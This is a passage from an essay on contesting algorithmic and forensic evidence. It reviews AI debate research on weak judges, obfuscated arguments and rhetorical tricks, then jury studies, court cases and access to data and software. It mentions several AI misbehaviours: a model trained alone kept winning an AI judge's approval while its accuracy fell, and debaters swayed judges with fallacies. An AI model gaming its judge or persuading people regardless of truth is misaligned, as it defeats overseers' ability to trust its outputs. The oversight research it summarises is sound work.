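*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) helps to explain why debate helps in some of these settings and not in others. In its experiments, one system proposed an answer to a problem in code, logic or mathematics, another criticised the answer, and a weaker system judged. Debate beat consultancy for three pairings of strong debaters with weaker judges, such as Claude Opus 4.6 arguing before Opus 4.5, but only if the judge was already capable enough.

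*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) covers code and logic and identifies two conditions for debate to help. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says. In the two pairings where debate didn't help, judges checked the proposed answers far less often once a critic had spoken, and summarised the criticism as if it were testimony. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, and a single independent critique gave most of the gain.

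The weakest judges may do better when the systems cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two systems worked through their disagreement together instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judge's accuracy by 6.3% on average, but stronger judges did about 3% worse. Apparently, judges who can follow a complicated argument learn something from seeing the systems oppose each other, while a joint account of where the systems disagree is more useful to judges who can't.

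### Disputed facts and firm beliefs

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose topics on which people often have prior opinions, whereas the judges in the story experiments had none. They asked people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to assess factual claims without access to the scientific sources. Debate again led to better judgments than consultancy. The human judges were right 70.1% of the time, and AI judges playing the part of particular kinds of people were right 78.5% of the time.

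*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while questioning a single consultant left it at about 50%.

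The improvement was statistically significant, but 57.6% is only slightly better than chance. These judges were members of the public who saw one debate each, with no quotations to check. Khan and colleagues had trained their judges, kept the best 21 of 30, and given them verified passages. Human judges were right in 84% to 88% of the debates between capable debaters with verified quotations, and in 58% to 70% of those without. The questions also differed, so the quotations may not explain the whole gap, but the person deciding a hearing should still want evidence they can check.

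Combining several people's votes improved accuracy. When Carro and colleagues weighted the votes in small groups by each judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting groups discuss the debate before answering did not improve accuracy further.

AI judges were less dependable. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read the debates, but the accuracy of a small open model, Gemma-3-4b, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief about the topic, debate made it slightly less accurate. An institution that wanted an AI system to decide between two others would need to test that system on debates, because its accuracy when answering alone is a poor predictor of its accuracy as a judge.

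The debates in Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, were more like a trial. Two AI systems used the same facts to accuse different suspects in a detective story, and 369 people each judged one debate. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as unnecessary jargon, fallacies or extra length. The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right. The researchers had kept only debates in which the trick changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so tricks might typically have a smaller effect. Only 30% of participants correctly identified which side had used a trick, and they were less likely than the others to believe that side.

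Judges named the true culprit 63% of the time when his accuser spoke first and 41% when his accuser spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order, but the evidence for that is weak. There were only four stories, and the order was fixed in each, with the culprit's accuser speaking first in two and second in the other two. He may just have been easier to accuse in the first two. Carro and colleagues cite earlier evidence of the opposite bias, towards whoever speaks second. The two rates suggest that judges were right only about half the time overall. These were hard cases, because the innocent suspects were the ones whom the stories' readers had most often blamed.

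Judges who cited physical evidence to explain their verdicts were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Paying attention to physical evidence may improve accuracy, or better judges may pay more attention to it. Instructing some judges to focus on it would show which explanation is right.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that a single AI persuader convinced people equally well of true and false claims when they were unsure of the answer. People resisted falsehoods better when they were already confident of the truth. A decision-maker who needs help to choose between two technical systems is unlikely to have that confidence.

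### Experiments on legal questions

Research on legal questions has mostly used AI judges. Johnson, Bilgin and Licato (2026), in *The Judge Effect in Two-Round Legal Debate on LegalBench*, had language models argue about contracts for two rounds. Adding an AI judge improved accuracy over the advocates alone in all three set-ups, each of which used one model in every role. This supports having a separate judge, but it does not show whether the judge would have done better or worse reading the contract without the debate.

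A court would also want to know whether an AI judge responds to what an advocate argues or to how well the advocate writes. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tests this using summaries of real cases. Strong and weak AI advocates argue each case twice, once from the facts alone and once with a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. The summary should help the weaker advocates catch up if judges respond to content, but make little difference if they respond to style. The same test would be worth running on human decision-makers, because if they respond to style, a party with a better writing system might win with a worse case.

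### Arguments whose flaw neither side can find

In the example of the missed payments, the rival always knew which half of the record was wrong. But in 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described experiments in which human debaters argued about tricky physics questions and this was not always true. A dishonest debater could give an argument with many steps, and both sides might know that it was wrong somewhere without being able to say where. Barnes called these obfuscated arguments.

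The standard illustration uses prime numbers. Suppose a huge number is the product of two large primes, and one system, Alice, claims that it is prime. She divides the possible factors into a million ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Her opponent, Bob, knows from a quick mathematical test that the number is not prime, but the test does not reveal the factors, and finding them could take an impractical amount of computing. Bob has to name a false step, so he guesses a range. It almost certainly contains no factor, and Alice wins. In this case the judge could run the quick test too, but many complicated arguments have no equivalent test.

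Long expert reports can have the same structure. If a conclusion depends on 200 independent steps and each has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, the chance that every step is correct is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%. An opponent who examined any one step would nearly always find it sound.

The theoretical result from 2018 avoids the difficulty by assuming the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the false step. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a later method, doubly-efficient debate, works for debaters with limited computing power, but on a narrower class of problems. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) offers a method for a broader class.

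In their version, Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into parts as before. Bob, the estimator, gives each part a probability of being true instead of naming the false one. Alice can then challenge a probability she thinks is wrong, and the debate moves to that part. In the prime example, Bob can say that each range has a one in a million chance of containing the smaller factor. Those chances add up to one expected mistake, which is enough to defeat an argument that needs every range to be empty. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can't show that any particular estimate is badly wrong, and Bob wins without finding the flaw.

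*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) summarises the guarantee that an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as a dishonest opponent, provided that certain stability assumptions hold. Roughly, a true claim must have at least one supporting argument whose conclusion holds despite small errors in the probabilities of its parts. The debaters must also be able to keep breaking the problem into smaller parts.

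Some forensic calculations may fail the stability condition, because small errors at each locus can multiply into a millionfold error in a DNA program's overall ratio. An expert could still defend a conclusion based on a ratio of 10 trillion, which such an error could reduce to 10 million, but not one based on a ratio of 10,000, which could fall below 1.

Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem in their debates about stories, where a wrong answer usually conflicted with a passage the other side could quote. Disputes between statistical models seem more vulnerable to such arguments, because each result depends on many assumptions and rarely on a single sentence that could be quoted.

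### What carries over to a hearing

Debaters in these experiments give reasons, whereas many rival systems give only a score. If one fraud model gives a score of 0.81 and another gives 0.34, the decider can't narrow the disagreement to a specific point. Michael and colleagues note that knowledge built from very many examples may have no short justification, and most fraud and credit models rely on knowledge of this kind. A language model could write arguments for the 0.34 score, but they would help only as far as the decider could check them against records.

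DNA programs come closer to debate because experts can compare their results locus by locus. In the California drug case, that comparison narrowed much of the disagreement to a few faint peaks, which the judge could not check. In *Hillary*, the dispute narrowed to whether the state laboratory had validated STRmix, a question Catena could answer. A challenger should therefore use the rival's output to find a question the decider can check, rather than rely on the conflicting numbers alone to persuade.

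The experiments also use questions with known answers, and exactly one debater is right. In a real dispute both systems may be wrong, and the decider may never find out whether she chose well, so she can't learn from her mistakes as the judges in the 2023 experiment could. The starting odds differ too. In the earlier insurance example, 82% of the flagged claims were fraudulent. Suppose two systems debate one of these claims before a decider who starts with no view, and her verdict is right 84% of the time whether the claim is honest or fraudulent. A verdict for the claimant would lower the chance of fraud to 46%. If she were right only 58% of the time, as in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, the chance would fall only to 77%.

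Irving and colleagues intended the debaters to be free to choose their answers, and even to agree with each other. Parties to a lawsuit rarely have that freedom. Debaters can also win by exposing a single flaw in the opponent's argument, which keeps debates short. Judges in court weigh all the evidence together, and often should, because a DNA expert can be wrong about one locus and right about the other 19. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that their rule fits poorly when an argument combines many pieces of weak evidence.

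Most of the experiments match the two sides evenly, often by using two copies of the same model. But litigants choose and pay for their own systems, and one side can usually pay more. Michael and colleagues discuss this imbalance when they compare debate with adversarial trials, where critics have long complained that results depend on the lawyers' skill and that American prosecutors have more money and better access to forensic laboratories than the defence.

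Other research suggests that a mismatch could matter a good deal. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) estimated that oversight by debate would succeed only 51.7% of the time if the overseen system were 400 Elo points stronger than its overseer. In chess, where the Elo scale originated, a 400-point lead means odds of about 10 to 1 of winning a game. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI changed people's views on policy by 4.6 percentage points more than 56 elite competitive debaters did, although the debaters had prepared for about eight hours on average. A human expert answering an AI-written argument may therefore be at a disadvantage even when she is right.

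Giving both sides the same model, as Michael and colleagues suggest for AI debates, would remove some of this imbalance. The sides would still not be exactly equal. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) found that models were more persuasive when they defended the view they already held, so if the shared model thinks a claim is fraudulent, the claimant gets the weaker advocate. Two copies of one model would also tend to miss the same flaws.

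Developers who sell systems to litigants may train them to persuade deciders, whether or not what they argue is true. The evidence on this problem favours letting the other side respond with its own system. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, reports experiments that used an AI judge's approval as the training signal on mathematics problems. A model trained alone kept gaining approval while its accuracy peaked and then fell, but when two models trained by debating each other, approval and accuracy both rose. A party who trains a system privately against a simulated judge, with no opponent, is using the first method.

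Before a hearing, someone could test the two conditions that Elasky and colleagues identified. Using past cases with known outcomes, they could check whether the rival system tells right decisions from wrong ones better than the decider does alone, and whether the decider actually verifies that system's criticisms. The second condition may be harder to meet in court, where expert evidence arrives as testimony and the decider often cannot repeat the work. A bank or university reviewing its own decision has the records. If one critique gives most of the benefit of a full debate, such a reviewer could ask the challenger for a single written criticism from a rival system and check each point against those records.

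## How judges and jurors choose between conflicting experts

When two DNA programs produce conflicting results in court, the judge or jury usually hears about each one from a human expert. In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court assumed that jurors could cope with conflicting expert testimony. It expected cross-examination, opposing evidence and instructions on the burden of proof to protect them from weak science that a judge had admitted. Economists and psychologists have since tested parts of that assumption, with mixed results.

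### When opposing interests bring out the facts

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) models parties who can withhold facts but can't lie about them, because the decider can verify whatever they disclose. Suppose a laboratory runs its program at four thresholds and reports only the most favourable result. A decider who knows that there were four runs, and which outcome the laboratory wants, can assume that each missing result is as bad for the laboratory as possible. The laboratory then does better by disclosing any result that is better than the decider would assume, so most of the facts come out even without an opponent.

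A judge or juror who doesn't know about the other runs can't reason this way, but an opposing party may disclose them. If the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, any result that hurts one side helps the other, so one of them will want her to see it. If their interests are only partly opposed, she also needs to be sceptical. In the California drug case, for example, the competing developers of STRmix and TrueAllele both had reason not to dwell on STRmix's ratio of zero.

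Disputes over software often don't meet the model's conditions. An opponent can't reveal a run of the software that she doesn't know about. A juror can verify that STRmix returned a ratio of 1 in 24, but not that this ratio was reasonable.

A model by Fluet and Lanzi (2021) is less favourable to adversarial procedure. Two opposed parties pay to gather information, choose what to disclose, and can then cross-examine each other. Cross-examination makes decisions worse in this model because it too often makes honest testimony look false, so both parties gather less information. The decider learns more if each side's advocate can question their own witness again afterwards. An expert who has admitted under cross-examination that she changed a program's settings should therefore get the chance to explain why.

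Laboratory experiments with competing advisers have produced conflicting results. *Nothing But the Truth?* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2008) found that competition made experts truthful enough to improve jurors' decisions, although game theory had predicted otherwise. Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari let two equally informed advisers with conflicting interests misreport what they knew, at a cost to themselves, and found that decisions were no better than with one adviser. The people who most need help may also gain the least. In *Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009), competing testimony alone did not bring unsophisticated people up to the level of sophisticated ones.

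### Whether jurors notice which expert is better

The psychologist Margaret Kovera has spent much of her career testing the safeguards that *Daubert* relied on, and reviews the results in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*. In a 2008 experiment, she and Lora Levett gave mock jurors a trial transcript in which a defence expert relied on either sound or flawed research. Some jurors also read testimony from a prosecution expert, who in one version criticised the defence expert's methods.

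Testimony from the prosecution's expert increased guilty verdicts whether the defence's research was sound or flawed, and whether or not the expert discussed the methods of that research. If the testimony had helped jurors spot bad science, it should have increased guilty verdicts more when the research was flawed. Hearing the experts conflict made jurors doubt both of them.

This helps a challenger who wants only to impeach, since a weak rival system might serve her nearly as well as a strong one. It harms accuracy, and it hurts a challenger who needs the jury to believe her own system. Prosecutors can use it too. In the experiment, the defence's case weakened because an opponent had contradicted its expert, and the same could happen to a defendant who, like Mills, relies on TrueAllele.

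Judges and lawyers did little better in related experiments that Kovera describes. Judges read about a study that an expert planned to rely on, and the study's quality did not affect whether they admitted it. Of the lawyers given the same materials, 95% said they would move to exclude the testimony, and they questioned the well-designed study as often as the flawed ones.

Some ways of explaining flaws did work. An opposing expert helped jurors when she used a visual demonstration to show each flaw and why it undermined the conclusion. Well-informed cross-examination helped jurors notice that a study lacked a control group, but not that a psychological test was unreliable. A challenger's expert would probably do better by displaying the disputed DNA peaks and showing what happens when the program counts them than by presenting a different ratio.

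### How far an opposing expert moves the verdict

An experiment on fingerprints measured how much of the prosecution's case an opposing expert can undo. Gregory Mitchell and Brandon Garrett gave 1,716 adults who were eligible for jury service one of five versions of a robbery trial. CSAFE's *Battling to a Draw* (2025), a summary from the forensic statistics centre that funded the work, gives these results:

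| Fingerprint testimony | Voted to convict |
|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| Prosecution expert only | 76% |
| Defence expert explains the general risk of error | 58% |
| Defence expert finds the comparison inconclusive | 38% |
| Defence expert excludes the defendant | 32% |

The prosecution's expert raised the conviction rate by 52 percentage points. An expert who excluded the defendant removed 44 of those points, and one who called the comparison inconclusive removed 38. This suggests that a rival system that returns no clear answer could help a challenger nearly as much as one that contradicts the first system. General criticism of the method removed only 18 points. In *Hillary* and *Porter*, criticism of the laboratory's testing was enough for a judge to exclude the evidence, but a jury that hears only general criticism may still convict.

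The average combines jurors who responded differently. Those who considered false acquittals worse than false convictions put the chance of guilt at 69% after the inconclusive result but only 52% after the exclusion. A challenger facing such jurors has more reason to want a rival system that gives a definite answer.

In CSAFE's announcement of the study, Mitchell says that these two kinds of testimony completely neutralised the fingerprint evidence. That slightly overstates the effect, because even with the exclusion testimony, the conviction rate was eight percentage points higher than with no fingerprint evidence. Jurors seem to have given the defence's expert a little less weight than the prosecution's.

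Garrett, Gutierrez and Scurich (2024) found a similar pattern in *The Impact of Defense Experts on Juror Perceptions of Firearms Examination Testimony*. Most participants convicted after hearing an unopposed firearms examiner, but significantly fewer did when the defence called an expert. Garrett and colleagues also found important differences between kinds of defence expert.

None of this shows that jurors' decisions became more accurate. The fingerprint experiment did not vary whether the prosecution's expert had made a mistake, so a juror who changed her vote may have corrected an error or abandoned a sound conclusion. Levett and Kovera's experiment varied the quality of the science, but the jurors did not notice.

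### Evidence from algorithms

Recent experiments on algorithmic evidence have mostly tested how jurors react to one program. Rogers and Vanderplas (2023), in *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials*, had 569 people read testimony about whether a bullet came from the defendant's gun. Some also read that an algorithm had compared the bullets and given a score between 0 and 1. Participants rated the evidence as highly reliable with or without the algorithm, and most ratings were so close to the top of the scale that the experiment could hardly have detected an increase in trust. The algorithm always agreed with the examiner, so the experiment could not show which one jurors would believe if the two disagreed.

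Jurors may not notice a conflict over the size of a likelihood ratio. Rogers and Vanderplas cite a 2018 experiment with a fingerprint program in which ratios ranging from 10 to 100,000 did not significantly change how likely jurors thought it was that the defendant had left the prints. *Helping jurors understand forensic reports*, from the National Association of Science Writers, describes similar work by the psychologist Kristy Martire, whose mock jurors found ratios of 450 and 495,000 about equally incriminating.

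Martire also found that weak evidence of guilt made more than half of the participants think the defendant more innocent. If the prosecution's program gives a ratio of 495,000, a rival program's ratio of 450 might have no effect on the jury, while a ratio of 5 might seem to clear the defendant, although all three ratios support the claim that he contributed. An expert could reduce both mistakes by explaining how each ratio changes the odds. A juror who starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 would reach about 495 to 1 with the first ratio, a little under 1 to 2 with the second, and 1 to 200 with the third.

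The label "AI" can reduce trust as well. In *Hypothetical Courtroom*, a student project, people's confidence in an expert fell after they learned the expert had used AI. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, warns that they too may systematically distrust AI recommendations. If jurors distrust both sides' systems equally, that distrust is a bigger risk for the side with the burden of proof.

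### Experts who favour the side that hired them

Jurors have some reason to doubt experts the parties have chosen. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score offenders on two standard tests of the risk of reoffending. Every expert received the same four files, but the researchers led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores.

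The largest difference between the prosecution and defence groups' average scores for the same offender was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would have scored that offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. Murrie stresses in the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* that not every expert showed the bias.

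Adversarial allegiance, the tendency of experts to favour the side that hired them, was stronger on the less standardised of two tests, according to Otzipka and Volbert (2026) in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*. Software should therefore reduce it if the settings are fixed in advance. An analyst who can choose the threshold and the number of contributors has more room to favour her side.

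Experts who agree on a number may present it differently. Otzipka and Volbert had 159 people with training in the field assess a child's statement about sexual abuse for the defence, for the lawyer representing the alleged victim, or for the court. The three groups' credibility ratings did not differ significantly, but those working for the defence emphasised evidence against the statement's credibility more. A structured method for comparing hypotheses did not reduce the effect. The sample was smaller than planned, so the experiment may have missed a modest difference in the ratings.

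Lawyers can also hire experts who already favor their side. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* notes that most studies of real cases show a pattern of partiality but can't explain it. Murrie and colleagues ruled out selection by lawyers by assigning the experts to sides themselves. With software, selection may be the larger problem, since a program has no information about who is paying for the run, but a lawyer may know which program tends to suit her client.

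### *Allen v. Milligan*

In *Allen v. Milligan* (2023), the US Supreme Court considered whether computer simulations should decide a dispute over electoral maps. About 27% of Alabama's residents were Black, but only one of its seven congressional districts had a Black majority. Voters argued that the map violated the Voting Rights Act and offered example maps with two such districts. Alabama replied that courts should compare its map with the typical map in a large set drawn by computer without considering race. The state relied on simulations by the voters' own experts, including a set of two million maps, none of which had two majority-Black districts.

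Alabama lost five to four. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the simulations did not reflect how Alabama draws its districts, because they left out some of the usual criteria, such as keeping communities together. A different choice of criteria could produce a different benchmark, and there were far more possible maps than any simulation could cover. He added that the Act could not require courts to judge "a contest of computers" with no reliable way to tell who had won.

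A majority of the justices joined that passage. Justice Brett Kavanaugh did not join a different part of the opinion, on how far the people who drew the example maps could consider race, so that part had only four votes. In dissent, Justice Clarence Thomas thought the simulations were good evidence that a race-neutral process would not produce two majority-Black districts.

The Court rejected a proposed legal test but did not hold simulations inadmissible. Roberts's objection is still a useful check on any contest between systems. Nobody can say which map is correct without first deciding what a fair map is. A DNA dispute does have a true answer, because the defendant either contributed to the sample or did not, and tests on known samples can show which program is right more often. The objection is stronger when both programs' results indicate that the defendant contributed and differ only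 in the size of the likelihood ratio.

### Neutral experts and court-run systems

A judge who distrusts the parties' experts can appoint her own. In federal courts, Rule 706 lets the judge do this at a party's request or on her own initiative. The appointed expert must tell the parties her findings, and any party may question her under oath before trial and cross-examine her at trial. The parties can still call their own experts. In most civil cases, the parties pay the court's expert in shares the judge sets.

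A neutral expert can study a problem for longer than a jury can. In the 1990s, a federal judge handling thousands of lawsuits over silicone breast implants appointed four scientists to review research on whether the implants caused disease. They took about two years and found no good evidence of a link. Few defendants could wait that long, but courts could use a shorter review of a DNA program in many later cases.

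Judges rarely appoint their own experts. When Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging surveyed federal judges for the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, in the early 1990s, only about one in five had ever done so. When they had, the outcome almost always matched the expert's advice. The experts may have been right, but this pattern also means that a neutral expert's mistake would probably decide the case.

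The same danger applies to a system that the court runs itself. The judge's queries to Copilot in *Weber* were a crude version of this. New York City's FST program belonged to a public medical examiner, not to a party, yet its fault was not exposed for years. A tie-breaking system could also share one side's mistakes. In the insurance example, an accurate and independent rival clears 38 of the 40 honest claimants whom system A has wrongly flagged. If the court consulted a third system that repeated 60% of A's false alarms, about 23 of those 38 would lose the tie-break, assuming the third system's errors were unrelated to the rival's.

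A neutral expert may therefore be most useful for validating the two systems on the same samples rather than running a third. The parties could challenge the expert's choice of samples, which is easier to argue about than the workings of a third program. The main drawback is the expense of making the samples and running the tests, which few individual cases could justify.

### Questioning the experts together

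Courts in Australia and England sometimes have opposing experts give evidence at the same time, a practice called concurrent evidence or "hot-tubbing". The experts usually meet beforehand and write a joint statement of what they agree and disagree about. At the hearing, the judge leads a discussion of the disputed points, and the experts can comment on each other's answers.

Joint statements by experts suit disputes over software because the experts can often find out why results differ before anyone testifies. In the California drug case, a joint statement could have given the judge the comparisons that the two camps later published in a poster and journal letters.

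Joint questioning lets the judge ask naive questions that a lawyer would avoid, but it may favour the more confident speaker. It best suits cases that a judge decides alone, since a jury would have to follow an unscripted technical discussion. In the joint statement, a defence expert might concede a point that the prosecution would otherwise have had to prove. Two experts trained in the same field may also agree on a wrong assumption, and then neither has a reason to mention it.

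Neither the fingerprint experiment nor Levett and Kovera's tested joint questioning, so we can't tell from them whether it would help jurors. The joint statement is the safer part of the procedure, because a judge can order one without changing how the jury hears the witnesses. The judge could require each expert to run their own program on the other's input data, where the software allows it, and to name the assumption that accounts for most of the remaining difference between their results.

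## Whether challengers can get the data and the software

A judge can order two experts to run their programs on each other's data only if somebody has kept the data and the experts are allowed to use the programs. A challenger who wants a rival analysis needs the raw input, the settings of the original run, a program she can lawfully use, someone qualified to operate it, and the money to pay for it. She rarely controls any of these at the start. The police, a laboratory or a company usually holds the data and the settings, and a software vendor decides who gets a licence.

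### Raw data in the German speed-camera cases

German courts have argued at length about raw data in disputes over small traffic fines. In June 2016 a Traffistar S 350 laser device recorded a driver in Saarland at 27 km/h over the limit, and he was fined €100. He asked for the raw measurements, but the device had not kept them. The expert he hired reported that he could not check the speed independently, even approximately. The local court convicted the driver, and a higher court refused his appeal because he had pointed to no specific error.

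Saarland's constitutional court, the Verfassungsgerichtshof des Saarlandes (2019), overturned both decisions. It accepted that the device had passed careful official tests and that errors were extremely rare. Under federal case law, a court may rely on such a standardised measurement until the driver raises a specific objection. But a driver may need the data to find one. The court therefore held that a measurement cannot support a conviction if the driver disputes it and complains that the raw data are missing, even if he gives no further reason. It added that nobody would let a laboratory destroy a blood or DNA sample right after analysis just because such analyses are usually right.

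The experts' evidence supports premise 5. Johannes Priester, an engineer, testified that he could check a measurement by applying his own models to the raw data, without knowing the manufacturer's secret algorithm. He would develop the models from many other measurements by the same type of device. Andreas Schütze, a professor of measurement technology, thought this method could produce a reliable algorithm, and that a few sets of data would be enough to rule out gross errors. So a challenger with good data can sometimes build a rival system without the developer's help.

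The national measurement institute, which had approved the device, thought such checks were pointless. The device can take 100 or more speed readings of each vehicle and reports a result only if they are consistent. The institute thought an outsider who repeated the calculation from the same readings would learn only whether the software could do simple arithmetic. The institute is right that recalculation would miss a fault that distorted every reading in the same way. But Schütze pointed out that the raw data would also show how many readings the device had rejected, which could reveal a situation the official tests had not covered.

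The Saarland ruling binds only courts in that state. In November 2020, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court took a narrower approach, holding that the right to a fair trial can entitle a driver to information that the authorities hold outside the case file. A Bavarian ruling, *Anspruch auf Einsichtnahme in Rohmessdaten bei Geschwindigkeitsmessungen* (2021), applies this to the raw data from a single measurement, if the authority has them. The Federal Constitutional Court restated the principle a few months later, although it dismissed the complaint in that case as poorly argued (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2021).

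In June 2023 the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2023) considered a complaint about the Leivtec XV3, a device that stored no raw data. It again dismissed the complaint because the driver had not explained in enough detail how the missing data violated his right to a fair trial. The federal prosecutor had argued that there was no agreed definition of raw data and that other checks were at least as good. The driver's lawyer replied that later tests had found errors in this type of device, and that experts thought raw data would have revealed them sooner. German drivers outside Saarland can therefore ask for raw data that exist, but they can't rely on a device to store any.

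In other cases, access depended heavily on the manufacturer and the local court. The Verfassungsgericht Brandenburg describes a case in which a court's own expert found a reading of 157 km/h plausible but could not verify it because the manufacturer did not supply the raw data. According to the Oberlandesgericht Bremen, a local court in 2022 granted a driver the measurement file, its key, the manual and the software version, but not the raw data or the other measurements in the series. A local court whose decision later came before the Verfassungsgerichtshof NRW (2025) called the Saarland requirements excessive.

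Defendants in DNA cases can often get the data more easily, because laboratories keep the electronic record of the peaks. The defence teams in *Mills* and the California drug case gave that record to Cybergenetics, which ran TrueAllele on it.

### Settings, licences and operators

The laboratory usually controls the software's settings. In the California case, its analysts refused to run STRmix at a lower threshold even when the prosecution asked. Some settings are also hard to find. *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, a study by Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues of New York City's former DNA program, FST, warns that important values may be hidden in a DNA program's source code. It recommends that developers display these values and adopt common file formats, so that outsiders can run several programs on the same input.

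A chatbot's prompt is one of its settings. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reports that the province's draft civil rules would let a court require a party who offers AI output to identify the system, its training data, the inputs and the prompts. Peter Lauwers, the judge who chairs the rules committee, gives the example of asking an AI system to compare a worker's "lack of productivity" with that of her colleagues, which would produce a different answer from a neutral question. Because prompts can reveal a lawyer's strategy, the draft would not give the other side an automatic right to see them, but a judge could exclude the output if the party kept them secret. A challenger who offered a rival system's output would therefore have to disclose the prompts or risk having the output excluded.

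Vendors can restrict access through their licences, and public bodies that build their own software can also refuse it. New York City's medical examiner would not let outside experts examine FST's source code or even a working copy of the program, although courts could have ordered the experts to keep it confidential. Matthews and colleagues argue that licences for software used in criminal justice should never forbid outside review or publication of the results. EuroForMix avoids this problem because it is open source, though its weaknesses also affect any challenge that relies on it.

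The May 2026 draft note to Rule 707 would make access part of the test of reliability. According to Furman, a judge would consider whether the opponent and independent evaluators can use the system, for example through "meaningfully available research licenses". The judge would also consider what records the system keeps and deletes, and whether the opponent has received the kind of information a human expert would have to disclose. The word "meaningfully" presumably excludes a licence that exists on paper but costs too much or forbids useful tests. These are only factors to weigh, so a judge could still admit the output of a closed system. The draft would also leave out most DNA evidence, which experts present under Rule 702. Law360 reports that officials may shelve the project, so a challenger would be unwise to rely on the draft.

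Even a program that anyone can download may need a skilled operator. After FST's code became public, Matthews and colleagues had to set up a database and a custom Windows service to run it, and write their own scripts because the program could not process many samples at once. The laboratory had handed over its validation data in 2012, after litigation in *People v. Collins*, but only on paper, so the defence team scanned the pages and typed up part of them. TrueAllele's maker will run a case for a defendant, who then doesn't need to find an operator but depends on a company with its own reputation to protect.

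### The European right to contest an automated decision

European data protection law gives some people a right to contest an automated decision without going to court first. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation that makes a significant decision about someone solely by automated means must generally let them obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. This right may not apply if a person genuinely makes the decision and uses a score as one input. Article 15 entitles the person affected to a copy of their personal data and to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such automated decisions.

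The Court of Justice of the European Union explained that phrase in February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to the customer's data. Handing over a complicated formula would not be enough, because most people could not understand it, but explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result might be.

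The credit agency could not withhold the disputed information simply by calling its method a trade secret. It would have to give it to a court or data protection authority, which would weigh the customer's rights against the company's. The ruling also prevents national law from deciding that balance in advance for every case.

The ruling gives a challenger less than she needs to run a rival model. She can use the explanation to find a wrong income figure or someone else's old debt, and her copy of the data supplies some of the input for another model. But neither article entitles her to the model that scored her, or to the other borrowers' records she would need to test a rival. The court saw the explanation as a way to help people contest decisions, and for many refused applicants it may be more useful than a second model's score.

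### The case for opening the challenged system

Critics of relying on a second program as the remedy can argue that it accepts too much secrecy, and FST is their best example. In their view, if a laboratory's program has a fault, the defendant should be able to find it directly instead of buying another program and hoping that the two disagree.

The medical examiner's office began using FST in April 2011, took it offline almost immediately, and restored it in June with changes. In 2016 a federal judge, Valerie Caproni, ordered the office to show the source code to a defendant's experts. The experts found an undisclosed function that contradicted the office's sworn testimony and published method. Caproni, who now sits on the federal evidence rules committee, later released the code to the public.

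FST checked each locus by adding up how common the detected alleles were in the population. The total should not have exceeded 100%, but errors sometimes made it do so. The hidden function removed a locus from the calculation if the total reached 97% in any of four reference populations, whether the locus strengthened or weakened the case against the defendant. An official said in 2017 that the office did not have to tell the state's forensic science commission about the change, because it did not affect the program's methodology.

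Matthews and colleagues tested that claim by running FST with the function on and off. It affected 104 of the 439 mixtures in the office's own validation study. For people who really had contributed, the change was usually small: 36 of 1,245 results moved to a different verbal category, such as from "strong" to "moderate" support. The researchers then compared 40 affected mixtures with 700 people whose DNA was not in them, making 28,000 comparisons. FST wrongly supported the presence of these people as follows:

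| Likelihood ratio for a non-contributor | Function off | Function on |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 18 | 14 |
| 10–100 | 4 | 7 |
| 100–1,000 | 0 | 1 |
| Above 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| All ratios above 1 | 23 | 23 |

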